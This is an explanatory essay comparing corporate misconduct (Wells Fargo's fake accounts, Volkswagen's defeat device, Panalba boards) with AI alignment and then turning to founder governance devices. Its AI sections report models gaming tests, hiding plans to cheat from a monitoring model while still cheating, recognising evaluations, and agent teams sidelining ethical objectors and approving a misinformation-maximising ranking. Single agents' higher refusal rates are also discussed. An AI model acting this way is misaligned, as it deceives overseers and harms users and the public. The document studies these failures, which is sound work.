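Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, said publicly that it started with what the customer needed. From 1998, its branch business, the Community Bank, increasingly relied on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. The bank reported the average number of products per household to investors as a sign of its success. In the branches, managers turned this strategy into sales goals for employees. Holmström notes that the bank measured its branch managers' performance every day.

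In a 2020 settlement with the US Justice Department, Wells Fargo admitted that these goals had led thousands of employees to break the law or sell people things they did not need. From 2002 to 2016, in a practice they called "gaming", employees forged signatures, opened accounts without permission and created PINs to activate debit cards that nobody had requested. They moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active. Some even changed customers' contact details so that the customers would not find out and the bank's survey staff could not reach them.

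In 2016 federal regulators cited about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. A wider review by the bank in 2017 raised the total to about 3.5 million accounts. Yet the bank earned little from them. Holmström, using figures from 2016, puts its gain at about $2.6 million. Employees had opened the number of accounts their managers wanted without bringing in the business those accounts were supposed to represent.

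The Community Bank's leaders knew about the gaming as early as 2002, and in 2004 an internal investigator called it a "growing plague". The leaders kept the sales model and told the board that the trouble came from individual wrongdoers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority over the sales goals but lacked the information to use it. The public learned of the pressure on staff from the *Los Angeles Times* in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015.

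In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the city and federal regulators. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over the practices. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, resigned the following month, and later accepted a $17.5 million fine and a ban from banking. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing, a restriction that lasted until 2025. The bank agreed to pay another $3 billion in the 2020 settlement. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the Community Bank, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

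The case fits Holmström's model of manipulation well, but money was only part of the pressure. Many employees feared losing their jobs if they missed their goals. A bank that abolished bonuses but kept dismissing people who sold too little would have much the same problem.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Wells Fargo's employees gamed a measure chosen by their own company, while the German car maker Volkswagen gamed a test set by American regulators. The regulators limit cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides because these gases contribute to smog and lung disease. To check a new model, they relied on a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The result was a proxy for how much the car would pollute on the road.

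When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017, it admitted how its emissions fraud began. In 2006, supervisors in its engine department realised that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the new American emission limits and attract enough buyers. So engineers wrote software to detect the test, known in American law as a "defeat device". It used signs such as the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves during a test on rollers. When these signs matched the test, the car ran its emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

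Some engineers objected in 2006, but a supervisor decided to go ahead anyway and told them, in effect, not to get caught. Several years later, parts of the exhaust system began to fail, and engineers suspected some cars were staying in test mode on the road. They made the software better at recognising a test, installed the new version in customers' cars, and told the customers it was an ordinary update.

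Volkswagen installed the defeat device in about 590,000 cars in the United States, counting similar software in larger engines, and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Outsiders discovered the problem by measuring something closer to the real goal. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. Their results, published in 2014, showed that both Volkswagens far exceeded the limit. The company gave regulators false technical explanations for more than a year, then admitted the truth in September 2015, after they had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

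Volkswagen agreed to $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mainly to buy back or repair cars and reduce pollution. Its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned but denied wrongdoing. American courts sent two employees to prison, one for seven years. In 2025 a German court convicted four other former managers and engineers.

The engineers who wrote the software were doing what their supervisors wanted, so at first this was a failure of social alignment that harmed the public. It also became a failure of direct alignment when the penalties hurt the shareholders.

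### Reward hacking and test awareness

The unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo resemble reward hacking in AI models. Developers often train models to write software by rewarding them when their code passes automatic tests. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators repeatedly found models passing the tests with code that was as useless to customers as the empty accounts. For example, models rewrote the tests, or wrote code that recognised the test questions and returned the expected answers.

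Something similar to the changed phone numbers has happened in AI training. In 2025 OpenAI researchers used a second model to read the reasoning of a model in training and penalise it for planning to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the first model learned to satisfy the second by no longer writing down its plans, but it continued to cheat.

Volkswagen's software is closer to what AI researchers call evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers have found that leading models can often do this, and that some mention in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In some experiments, models behaved worse when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with being in a test. Good results in a safety test may therefore be as poor a guide to a model's ordinary behaviour as the laboratory test was to that of Volkswagen's cars. But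 Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the software to switch between two modes, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests through general training without anyone intending it. A model that recognises a test also does not necessarily change its behaviour.

The people in both companies knew what the measures were for. A clerk who forged a signature knew that the customer did not want the account, but she did it to earn a bonus or keep her job. Volkswagen's engineers knew that the emissions limits were meant to keep the air clean. This is the familiar agency problem, in which people act on private motives.

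A trained model may have no such private motive. If its developers reward it for passing tests, passing tests may be the goal it learns. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point* illustrates the difference with spoofing, in which a trader places orders and quickly cancels them to mislead the market. American law makes intentional spoofing a crime. In simulations, AI agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to do the same because it moved prices in their favour, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

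The contrast is not complete. Some models that cheat on a programming task will answer, if asked, that the user would not have wanted it, so they can describe the purpose correctly even though it did not determine what they did. People also sometimes lose sight of a purpose they once knew, which researchers in management accounting call surrogation. For example, a manager whose task is to make customers more satisfied may come to believe that the score on the satisfaction survey is the same as the customers' satisfaction.

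The difference also narrows over time as a company decides whom to keep. If a branch promotes people who hit the sales goal and dismisses those who miss it, employees who refuse to open false accounts fall behind and leave. Those who remain are increasingly people whose behaviour fits the target, even if no one's values have changed. Training has a similar effect on a model by strengthening whatever behaviour earned the reward.

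## Do well-meaning members make a well-behaved organisation?

Some of Volkswagen's engineers objected to the defeat device, and the company installed it anyway. Cases like this make it doubtful that decent employees are enough to keep a company honest, but they cannot show what the same people would have done on their own. The vote on the product launch showed that a board's judgments can logically differ from its members'. To find out whether groups in practice do harm that their members would condemn, researchers can give individuals and groups the same decision, or give similar groups different instructions.

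### The Panalba boards

Between 1972 and 1977, Armstrong had 319 groups of students and managers play the board of Upjohn, an American drug company (*Social Irresponsibility in Management*, 1977). The case was real, but Armstrong made up some details. Upjohn's antibiotic Panalba brought in about $18 million a year, 12 percent of the company's gross income in the United States. Scientists estimated that the drug caused 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, and competitors sold equally good drugs at about the same price without serious side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to ban Panalba.

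Each board had seven members and 45 minutes to choose among five options. It could withdraw the drug at once, stop production but sell the remaining stock, stop advertising, carry on until the ban took effect, or fight the ban by legal and political means while marketing the drug as hard as before.

Of 71 students, teachers and managers who only read that Upjohn had fought the ban, 97 percent called this socially irresponsible. Only 2 percent said they would have done the same if they had been chairman. The boards decided very differently, and their decisions depended on what Armstrong had told them about their duty.

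| Version of the board | Groups | Fought the ban | Chose an option in between | Withdrew the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated duty | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Duty to shareholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Duty to all stakeholders | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Seats for customers, employees, suppliers and the community | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Before the role-play, Armstrong asked 268 of the participants which role they would adopt as managers. Seventy-six percent chose a duty to all stakeholders and 21 percent a duty to shareholders. Afterwards, members of boards with no stated duty rated their own conduct as closer to the shareholder role than they had predicted.

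The scripts explain part of the contrast between readers and boards. Three of the seven members of the ordinary board favoured Panalba from the start, including a doctor who had prescribed it for years and seen nothing wrong. The president's script mentioned a judge who might block the FDA and a lobbyist who hoped to have it overruled. The readers saw none of this. Armstrong also never had anyone play a scripted director alone, so his results cannot separate the effect of being in a group from the effect of the role.

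The comparison between the two stated duties is fairer because both sets of boards used the same seven scripts. Of the boards with a duty to shareholders, 76 percent fought the ban, compared with 23 percent of those with a duty to all stakeholders. But Armstrong also gave the two sets different figures, which he had invented. Boards with a duty to shareholders saw only the shareholders' losses, $20 million from withdrawing the drug and $4 million from fighting the ban. Boards with a duty to all stakeholders also saw that fighting the ban would cost customers $33.8 million in deaths and illness, and that withdrawing the drug would cost customers nothing.

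When Armstrong showed the customers' losses to boards with no stated duty, they were no less likely to fight the ban. He reports that changing the duty alone did not work either, but gives no results for that test. If he is right, directors acted on the harm to customers only when they both knew its size and regarded customers as their responsibility.

Armstrong attributed the boards' decisions to the pressure of the role, because he found little difference between kinds of people. Among boards with no stated duty, 72 percent of the Swedish ones, 79 percent of the American ones and 90 percent of those from six other countries fought the ban. So did 73 percent of groups of managers, mostly over 30, and 81 percent of groups of younger participants. The differences by country and age were not statistically significant, though with so few groups Armstrong could have missed a moderate one. He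 ran about 40 percent of the sessions himself and 32 other people ran the rest, with similar results. That makes it less likely that he influenced the outcome, but sessions within one study are not independent replications.

The real Upjohn also fought the ban, with an injunction and political pressure, and had to take Panalba off the American market in March 1970. In 1979 it told Armstrong that it would fight the ban again. *The Case of the Detrimental Drug* (Armstrong, 1980) includes the company's reply, which said that the FDA was wrong and that some thirty countries, including Britain and Canada, allowed the drug. Upjohn's directors may therefore have doubted that Panalba was killing people, whereas Armstrong told his boards that the estimate of deaths came from impartial experts. Even so, some of his participants misread the information in a way that made the harm look smaller, so a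 sincere belief that a product is safe can itself be a result of the director's role.

### Does a stated duty change what directors do?

Armstrong's participants had no money at stake, which may explain why a few sentences about stakeholders had such a large effect. Sven Fischer and co-authors ran a laboratory experiment with a statement of duty modelled on German company law, which traditionally includes social standards. The duty to stakeholders did not overcome participants' financial incentives, nor did it make them more considerate of others when no incentive conflicted with it.

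The two experiments differ too much for one to refute the other. Armstrong's boards also had figures on the harm to each group, and they discussed a vivid case involving deaths. But real directors' pay and careers depend on profit, so Fischer's result is a reason to expect less from a new statement of duty than Armstrong's result suggests. The aftermath of the Business Roundtable's pledge fits that expectation.

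Experienced directors can see an ethical problem and still feel bound to ignore it. Rose (2007), in *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility*, found that directors recognised the social consequences of their decisions but believed the law required them to take any legal course that maximised shareholder value. They sometimes chose what they could defend in court over what they thought right. Rose concluded that more ethics teaching would have little influence on many of them. American courts leave directors a lot of freedom, so some of these directors may have given up their own standards for a legal duty that was less strict than they thought.

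In a later review of experiments, *Effects of corporate social responsibility and irresponsibility policies*, Armstrong and Green (2012) concluded that codes of ethics do reduce the risk of irresponsible decisions if the codes require fair treatment of stakeholders alongside long-term profit. They considered management support and accounts of the effects on stakeholders important to success, and were sceptical of governments imposing such policies by law.

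This evidence doesn't imply that people behave worse merely because they decide together. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2009), in *Group versus individual decision-making*, compared group and individual decisions in a game where one side makes a gift and the other chooses how much to give back. When groups voted publicly without discussion, their choices matched those of their median member, whose own choice ranked in the middle of the group. If that is typical, the Panalba boards' harmful choices came less from voting as a group than from what the members thought a board was for.

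### Leaving it to someone else

A group can also fail because each member expects another to act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students in New York talk over an intercom from separate rooms, then played a recording that sounded like one of the participants having a seizure. Of the students who believed that they alone could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who thought four others were.

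Later research supports the effect on individuals, but its findings are less bleak. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others made each person less likely to help, though the effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues later examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and somebody was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

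These findings are compatible, because an emergency may need only one helper. If five people each have a 31 percent chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84 percent

That is almost the same as the 85 percent for a lone bystander, so the victim is about as likely to get help from five hesitant bystanders as from one who feels fully responsible.

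A company often needs more than one person to act. On a seven-member board that decides by majority, a director who wants to withdraw a drug needs three others to agree. An engineer who objects to a design has done her part, but nothing changes if her supervisor overrules her. So the same reluctance that does little damage on a street corner can do serious damage in an organisation where an objection has no effect until others take it up.

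### AI agents working as a company

Experiments with people rarely compare a group with an individual who is otherwise identical to its members. Researchers can make this comparison with AI by using the same model for every agent. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with "AI organisations", in which several agents with different roles communicate and work toward a common goal. Five of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic, and its main results concern Anthropic's own Claude models.

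Shen and colleagues used twelve tasks. In ten of them, the agents worked as a consulting firm writing a business proposal for a client. These ten briefs were based on enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, including the cases against Wells Fargo and Volkswagen. One brief came from a fictional bank that wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 percent and had noticed that its most profitable borrowers were often poor or from minority communities. It was based on the lender Countrywide's $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending.

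In the consulting firm, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and instructions to simulate their discussion before writing. This made it less likely that any difference between the two came merely from mentioning roles such as research director or cost analyst.

Seven AI models from several developers graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business success and for ethics. For business success, they played a sceptical client and judged whether the proposal addressed the client's problem and whether its ideas were original, specific, quick to carry out and profitable. For ethics, they used eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. The criteria included freedom from discrimination, respect for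 privacy and opposition to cruelty.

The other two tasks were to write software, which Shen and colleagues could score by running it. One program recommended fifty articles from a news collection in which the researchers had given fake stories more views on average. Its business score depended on total views and its ethics score on the share of misinformation. The other program decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the program could save money by treating fewer people, at the risk of missing real cases.

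With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, the organisations did better on business but worse on ethics than single agents, on average, in both kinds of work. In the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale. They also refused more often, and refusals earned very high ethics scores. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the difference fell by only about a fifth, to 2.27 points.

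An AI grader might reward cautious wording, so the researchers also paid people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters, who did not know which system had written each proposal, gave the organisations an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI graders' averages for the same proposals were 0.42 and 0.85. The raters were members of the public rather than experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, but they also rated the organisations lower than the single agents.

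Two responses to the lending brief illustrate the scores. In one run, a single agent declined to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested clearer fees, financial education and loans that help people build a credit history. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. One organisation proposed using postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 to find profitable borrowers, and designing products that would keep them refinancing. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, which the proposal addressed by adding a plan to document a business justification for regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

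The organisation served its client better but the client's customers worse, so its direct alignment improved while its social alignment declined. It also departed further from what Anthropic wanted, because Anthropic had trained the model to limit what it would do for a client.

### How the organisations lost their constraints

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and identified two main causes. The first is that splitting up a task can drop any requirement that isn't included in a subtask. A manager might ask one agent for financial projections and another for a web search, without mentioning borrowers to either. Agents given such narrow jobs contributed without considering borrowers. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, as did single agents, which had the whole brief.

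The news task produced an extreme example. A single agent wrote a ranking formula that penalised articles likely to be false, and 20 percent of its recommendations were misinformation. In an AI organisation, one agent wrote documentation that gave reducing misinformation as a goal, but another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they looked false. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the organisation's recommendations. The organisation reached 4.1 million views, compared with the single agent's 2.7 million.

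That code may well have been a blunder, because its formula directly favoured falsehood and did not use expected views. If so, the agents failed to coordinate and were not knowingly trading truth for profit, though the result would be just as bad for the news site's readers. Shen and colleagues accept that a failure of capability can also become a failure of alignment.

The second cause is that agents who noticed a problem could not make the others respond. In the consulting firm, agents busy with their own subtasks ignored emails about ethics, then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them and to those who refused to take part. The communications director therefore assembled the proposal mostly from the work of agents who had cooperated. Other agents stayed involved but were too accommodating, adding a warning to a harmful idea where an agent working alone would have dropped it.

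As a safeguard against this, agents on the software teams had to get a colleague's approval for their work. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked for approval from a colleague who had written a more balanced algorithm. The colleague approved it without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and signed off.

Shen and colleagues compare this to diffusion of responsibility, and suggest that having a reviewer may make each agent less careful because it assumes someone else is looking after ethics. The messages are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, since the reviewers may instead have treated the tests as their whole job. To separate the two explanations, researchers could follow Darley and Latané's approach and tell some agents that a colleague will check their work and others that nobody will.

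Shen and colleagues tested 90 consulting firms of 3 to 16 agents, some strictly hierarchical and others with no hierarchy, and found that the structure made little difference. The agents' instructions mattered more. In some firms, the researchers told a proportion of the agents to ignore ethics, and the ethics score fell as that proportion rose. Even a few such agents made an otherwise well-behaved firm less ethical without a matching gain in business.

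### Where the difference shrank or disappeared

The results for Opus 4.1 do not hold for every model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later in 2025. The table gives the organisations' average score minus the single agents', after rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
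|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethical difference between single agents and organisations nearly disappeared in consulting and sepsis treatment, and so did most of the organisations' business advantage. Single agents hardly changed in these two tasks, so the improvement was specific to agents working together. Two of the consulting briefs, on a Detroit car plant and on election sentiment, still led to a few proposals with very low ethics scores. In the news task, single agents and organisations became more careful by the same amount, so the difference between them did not change.

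The evidence from other models is weaker. With Claude Sonnet 4, single agents and organisations had similar business scores, and the organisations' lower ethics scores were most noticeable when the researchers told the agents to ignore ethics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in an organisation. GPT-5-mini was poor at working in a team, and its agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly. Grading the GPT models by a rubric based on OpenAI's published specification changed the results little, since differences appeared in only some of the briefs.

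The ethics scores are also narrow, measuring only how closely a proposal or program follows a standard that the researchers took from the developer or set for the task. The highest-scoring choice is not always the best one overall. A sepsis program that treated every patient would miss no cases and score perfectly, but it would far exceed the hospital's budget. But in the consulting tasks, most people would probably agree with the standard, because each brief invited conduct that a regulator had already tried to stop.

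Anthropic's involvement could bias the study in either direction. The company has an interest in showing that its newer model is safer, but the main finding is unflattering to a product it sold. Running the code and using human raters provided checks that did not depend on an AI grader's opinion, though the human ratings covered only Opus 4.1.

The study therefore shows that an organisation can violate a standard that each of its members would usually follow alone. As Shen and colleagues put it, "alignment does not compose by default." A single clear case is enough to refute the assumption that safe members guarantee a safe organisation. This does not show that organisations are generally worse than individuals, and the results for Opus 4.5 suggest that better members can sometimes remove most of the problem.

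Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, which showed that an attacker can get harmful results from a combination of safe models by dividing the work among them. In the newer experiments, the manager agent divided the work for efficiency, and nobody planned the division to get around the models' training.

### How the boards and the AI teams differ

The Panalba directors and the consulting agents both neglected harm that fell outside their job as they understood it. Every director had read about the deaths, so a lack of information cannot explain why the boards fought the ban. Many of the consulting agents, however, worked on a fragment of the problem and had little occasion to think about borrowers. A remedy for one failure may not help with the other. Seeing the customers' losses did not improve the decisions of Armstrong's boards with no stated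 duty, but an agent writing financial projections might behave differently if its instructions mentioned the borrowers.

A large company can have both problems at once. At Wells Fargo, the leaders of the branch business knew about the false accounts and kept the sales goals in place, while the board did not have all the facts.

People and AI agents also have different reasons for going along. An employee who objects may lose a promotion or her job, but the AI agents had no careers to protect. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the agents' compliance to training that rewards helpfulness, which tends to make an agent accommodate a colleague's request much as it would a user's. This habit is useful in ordinary work but dangerous when a colleague wants approval for a harmful plan.

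Objectors also had fewer options in the AI organisations. A person whose colleagues stop inviting her to meetings can resign, or go to a regulator or a newspaper. The consulting agents could write only to the agents on their contact lists, so when those agents stopped answering, an objector had no one else to tell.

AI organisations are much easier to test than human ones. Shen and colleagues ran each software task fifty times and could read what the agents had written to one another, which no one can do with a real board. But a good result on one task may not carry over to another. A buyer who had tested organisations of Opus 4.5 agents only on consulting and sepsis treatment would have had little reason to expect them to recommend more fake news than a single agent would.

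## Can a founder bind a company to its purpose?

A founder can choose a company's first purpose and managers, but she will eventually sell her shares, retire or die. Whoever controls the company next may want something else. Hart and Zingales argue that the way companies change hands can cause a company to lose its purpose even if most of the new shareholders have the founder's values.

### Amoral drift

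Their model of amoral drift starts with a takeover bid. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each if it keeps its factory clean and $110 if it pollutes. A bidder who cares only about money plans to pollute and offers every shareholder $105 a share. He says that if he gets more than half the shares, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at $101.

One shareholder owns a single share and hates pollution. If she knew her decision would settle the matter, she would count the harm as a $40 loss, far more than she could gain. But she has to decide without knowing what the others will do.

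| | She sells | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The bid fails | $105 | A share worth $100 |
| The bid succeeds | $105 | $101 |

Selling leaves her $4 better off if the bid succeeds and $5 better off if it fails, since she can then buy another share for $100. The harm hardly affects her choice, because one share is very unlikely to decide the outcome. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the $40 loss is an expected loss of only 4 cents. She sells, the others reason the same way, and the bidder makes $5 on each share.

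The same shareholders would reject pollution in a vote. Polluting would add $10 to the value of a shareholder's share, but her vote causes that gain, and the harm, only if it decides the result. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, she weighs an expected gain of 1 cent against an expected loss of 4 cents and votes against polluting.

Takeovers do not push polluting companies to clean up. Someone who wanted to clean up a polluter would have to pay at least $110 a share for a business that would then be worth $100. Hart and Zingales conclude that, without restrictions on takeovers, listed companies will tend to give little weight to the harm they do. If the board of a clean company expects a bid from a buyer who would pollute, it may start polluting first to keep the company independent.

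The result depends on the model's assumption that people feel responsible for harm their own choices cause, but not for harm they fail to prevent. An investor who also felt guilty about failing to act might launch a clean bid. But if her guilt were proportional to her stake, she would already need to own more than a quarter of the company for it to outweigh the $10 loss on each share. A shareholder who followed Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only as she would want everyone to act would compare the $5 gain with the full $40 and refuse to sell.

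Competition can also reduce how much money owners give up by refusing to pollute, even as it forces their company to close. Suppose a clean factory spends $9 on each item and a dirty one spends $6. At a price of $10, staying clean costs the owners $3 an item. If competition lowers the price to $8, a clean factory has to close, and its owners give up only the $2 an item they could have made by polluting. If a dirtier rival takes over its customers, closing may not even reduce the pollution.

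Hart and Zingales accept that takeovers are now a weaker threat in the United States. Delaware's courts have made it difficult to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Many boards can also use a "poison pill", which lets other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a hostile bidder acquires too many. In effect, the bidder first has to win a shareholder vote. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign for change, also need other shareholders' votes. But much of the voting power belongs to fund managers, who may believe they have a duty to vote for the highest share price, whatever their own investors prefer.

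### Charters and extra votes

Founders have several ways to try to keep a company from drifting from its purpose. These methods differ in who can act when the company abandons that purpose, and in how later owners or managers can remove the protection.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Against whom | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause in the charter | Shareholders, by suing | Directors | The board and shareholders amend the charter |
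| Dual-class shares | The founder, by voting | Directors | The founder sells, dies or changes her mind |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders with a large enough stake, by suing | Directors | The board and shareholders amend the charter |
| Purpose trust | An enforcer chosen by the founder or a court | Trustees | The trust's terms or a court allow a change |
| Danish foundation | A state regulator, within narrow limits | The foundation's directors | The foundation sells, if its charter allows |

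The simplest method is to put a clause in the company's charter. A precise clause, such as a ban on a certain chemical, is easy to check but may become useless when the technology changes. A broad one, such as a commitment to protect the environment, leaves the directors to decide what it requires. Founders can also make a clause harder to amend by requiring more than a simple majority, though Hart and Zingales warn that courts might not uphold a permanent clause against the wishes of later shareholders.

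Hart and Zingales imagine a system in which courts would enforce whichever mission the founder chose, but they doubt it would work. Shareholders in a company founded to make money could sue directors who gave up profit, and shareholders in one founded to protect the environment could sue directors who pursued profit too narrowly. However, courts already leave most decisions to directors under the business judgment rule, and a mission statement is even harder to apply than a profit goal.

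A founder can use dual-class shares to keep control of the company without relying on a court. She sells shares with one vote each to the public and keeps shares with, for example, ten votes each. If she keeps 10 percent of all the shares, she has about 53 percent of the votes and can choose the board. Google and Facebook both have structures of this kind.

Dual-class shares protect the founder's control, which serves her purpose only while she still believes in it and can act on it. Hart and Zingales cite the media company Viacom as a warning. In 2016 its executives and the family of its controlling shareholder, who was in his nineties, went to court over whether he was still mentally competent. Other shareholders owned most of the company but could not outvote him.

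### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific benefit to people other than its shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter allows almost any kind of benefit, including artistic, medical and scientific ones. Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter.

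The same section makes this duty hard to enforce. Directors meet it if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the people the company is meant to benefit. If a company that promised to protect a river pollutes it, neighbours can still use ordinary environmental law, but they cannot sue the directors for failing to balance their interests.

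Only shareholders can bring that claim. Under section 367, they must together own at least 2 percent of the company. If it is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 percent. An investment fund could easily hold that much of a listed company worth $10 billion. In an unlisted company of the same value, the shareholders would need a combined stake of $200 million. People with that much invested may well care about the river, but they also have a lot to gain if the company chooses profit.

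The law on public benefit corporations gives directors more freedom than it takes away. A director who gives up profit to protect a river is fairly safe from a lawsuit, and so is one who considers the river and chooses profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that scholars regard the public benefit corporation as almost redundant, since directors of an ordinary company already have much of this freedom. The practical difference is that directors of a public benefit corporation can be open about having aims other than profit, whereas that openness got the owners of craigslist, an ordinary company, into trouble.

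Every two years, a public benefit corporation must also give its shareholders a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and the results. The directors choose the standards, and the law does not require the company to publish the statement or have it audited by an outside party, though the company's charter or bylaws may. *A Strong First Step* (2026) defends the form, arguing that directors who take the reports seriously will use them to review their decisions, and that the commitment helps create a culture. This is plausible for a company whose leaders already care about the purpose, but leaders who do not can meet the requirement with a perfunctory report.

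Delaware once required a two-thirds shareholder vote for a company to give up its status as a public benefit corporation. It repealed that rule in 2020, so a simple majority is now usually enough once the board has proposed the change. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) concludes that the law's default rules have significant limitations that weaken the form as a commitment.

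Investors do not seem to be put off by public benefit corporations. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) examined early investment in these companies, and Kiplinger's *What Are Public Benefit Corporations (PBCs)?* gives the figures. Between 2013 and 2019, 295 of them in Delaware raised private funding, including $2.5 billion from venture capital funds, which invested in them at a rate similar to that for conventional companies. The software company Veeva was already listed when it became a public benefit corporation in 2021. According to ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism*, 99 percent of its shareholders supported the change, and a Veeva executive said the company had not seen it as a trade-off with financial performance.

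These results may mean that investors are willing to accept lower returns for a good purpose, or that they expect the legal form to cost them nothing. Veeva's own account fits the second explanation better. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need cases in which the purpose and the share price clearly conflicted.

### Trusts and foundations

A founder can take the decision away from shareholders by giving the controlling shares to an owner that cannot profit from them, such as a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves an aim, such as protecting nature, so it has no beneficiaries who can sue, and the founder or a court has to appoint an enforcer. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, an American clothing company, gave all the company's voting shares to a purpose trust.

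Whether a founder can bind a company to its purpose depends heavily on who can enforce that purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises this problem with Anthropic's trust, which can reportedly be enforced by the company and by large enough groups of its shareholders. Shareholders might sue trustees who damage the company, but have little reason to sue those who tolerate something harmful and profitable.

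Northern Europe has much longer experience with foundations that own companies. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, report that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the shipping company Maersk. The founder typically donates a controlling stake late in life, and under Danish law cannot take it back. The foundation's directors usually choose their own successors and receive a fixed fee. A bidder like the one in Hart and Zingales's model would have to persuade these directors to sell, though they would gain nothing personally from the higher price.

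Hardly anyone can remove these directors. A Danish regulator checks that they follow the law and the foundation's charter, but it can replace them only for gross violations, which do not include poor management. Private citizens generally cannot sue them for mismanagement.

Foundation ownership has proved durable. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since 1882, even though the brewer is now a listed multinational. Hansmann and Thomsen followed 110 foundation-owned companies for about five years and found that only one foundation sold its stake.

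But the purpose that lasts may be modest. The Hempel Foundation's charter, described as typical, puts the continuation of the Hempel companies first and provides for supporting charitable causes out of the profits. Such a charter settles who owns the company and where its spare money goes, but it does not stop the company from polluting to earn that money.

A 1969 federal tax law limits American founders' use of this model by barring private foundations from owning more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares. The chocolate maker Hershey is an exception, because a charitable trust that funds a school still controls it. In 2002 the trustees, whom the founder had relied on to look after his gift, tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them, and the company stayed independent.

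### How foundation-owned companies perform

In studies of Denmark, Germany and Sweden, foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others, though Jensen and Meckling's theory gives reasons to expect them to do badly. The people who ultimately control these companies have no money at stake, and nobody can easily dismiss them.

The Danish comparison has some weaknesses. Foreign companies often buy successful Danish businesses, which then leave the stock exchange and the data, while foundations generally refuse to sell. Foundation-owned companies may also earn a high average return because they have limited capital and invest only in their best projects. The smaller ones tend to do worse than comparable companies.

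Hansmann and Thomsen therefore compared foundation-owned companies with one another. Using data from 2003 to 2008, they scored each company from 0 to 5 on how much its foundation kept its distance from the business, as an owner would. A foundation scored higher if, for example, it had its own office or shared no more than two directors with the company. Return on assets was 1.1 percentage points higher for each extra point, a large difference when the average return was 5 percent.

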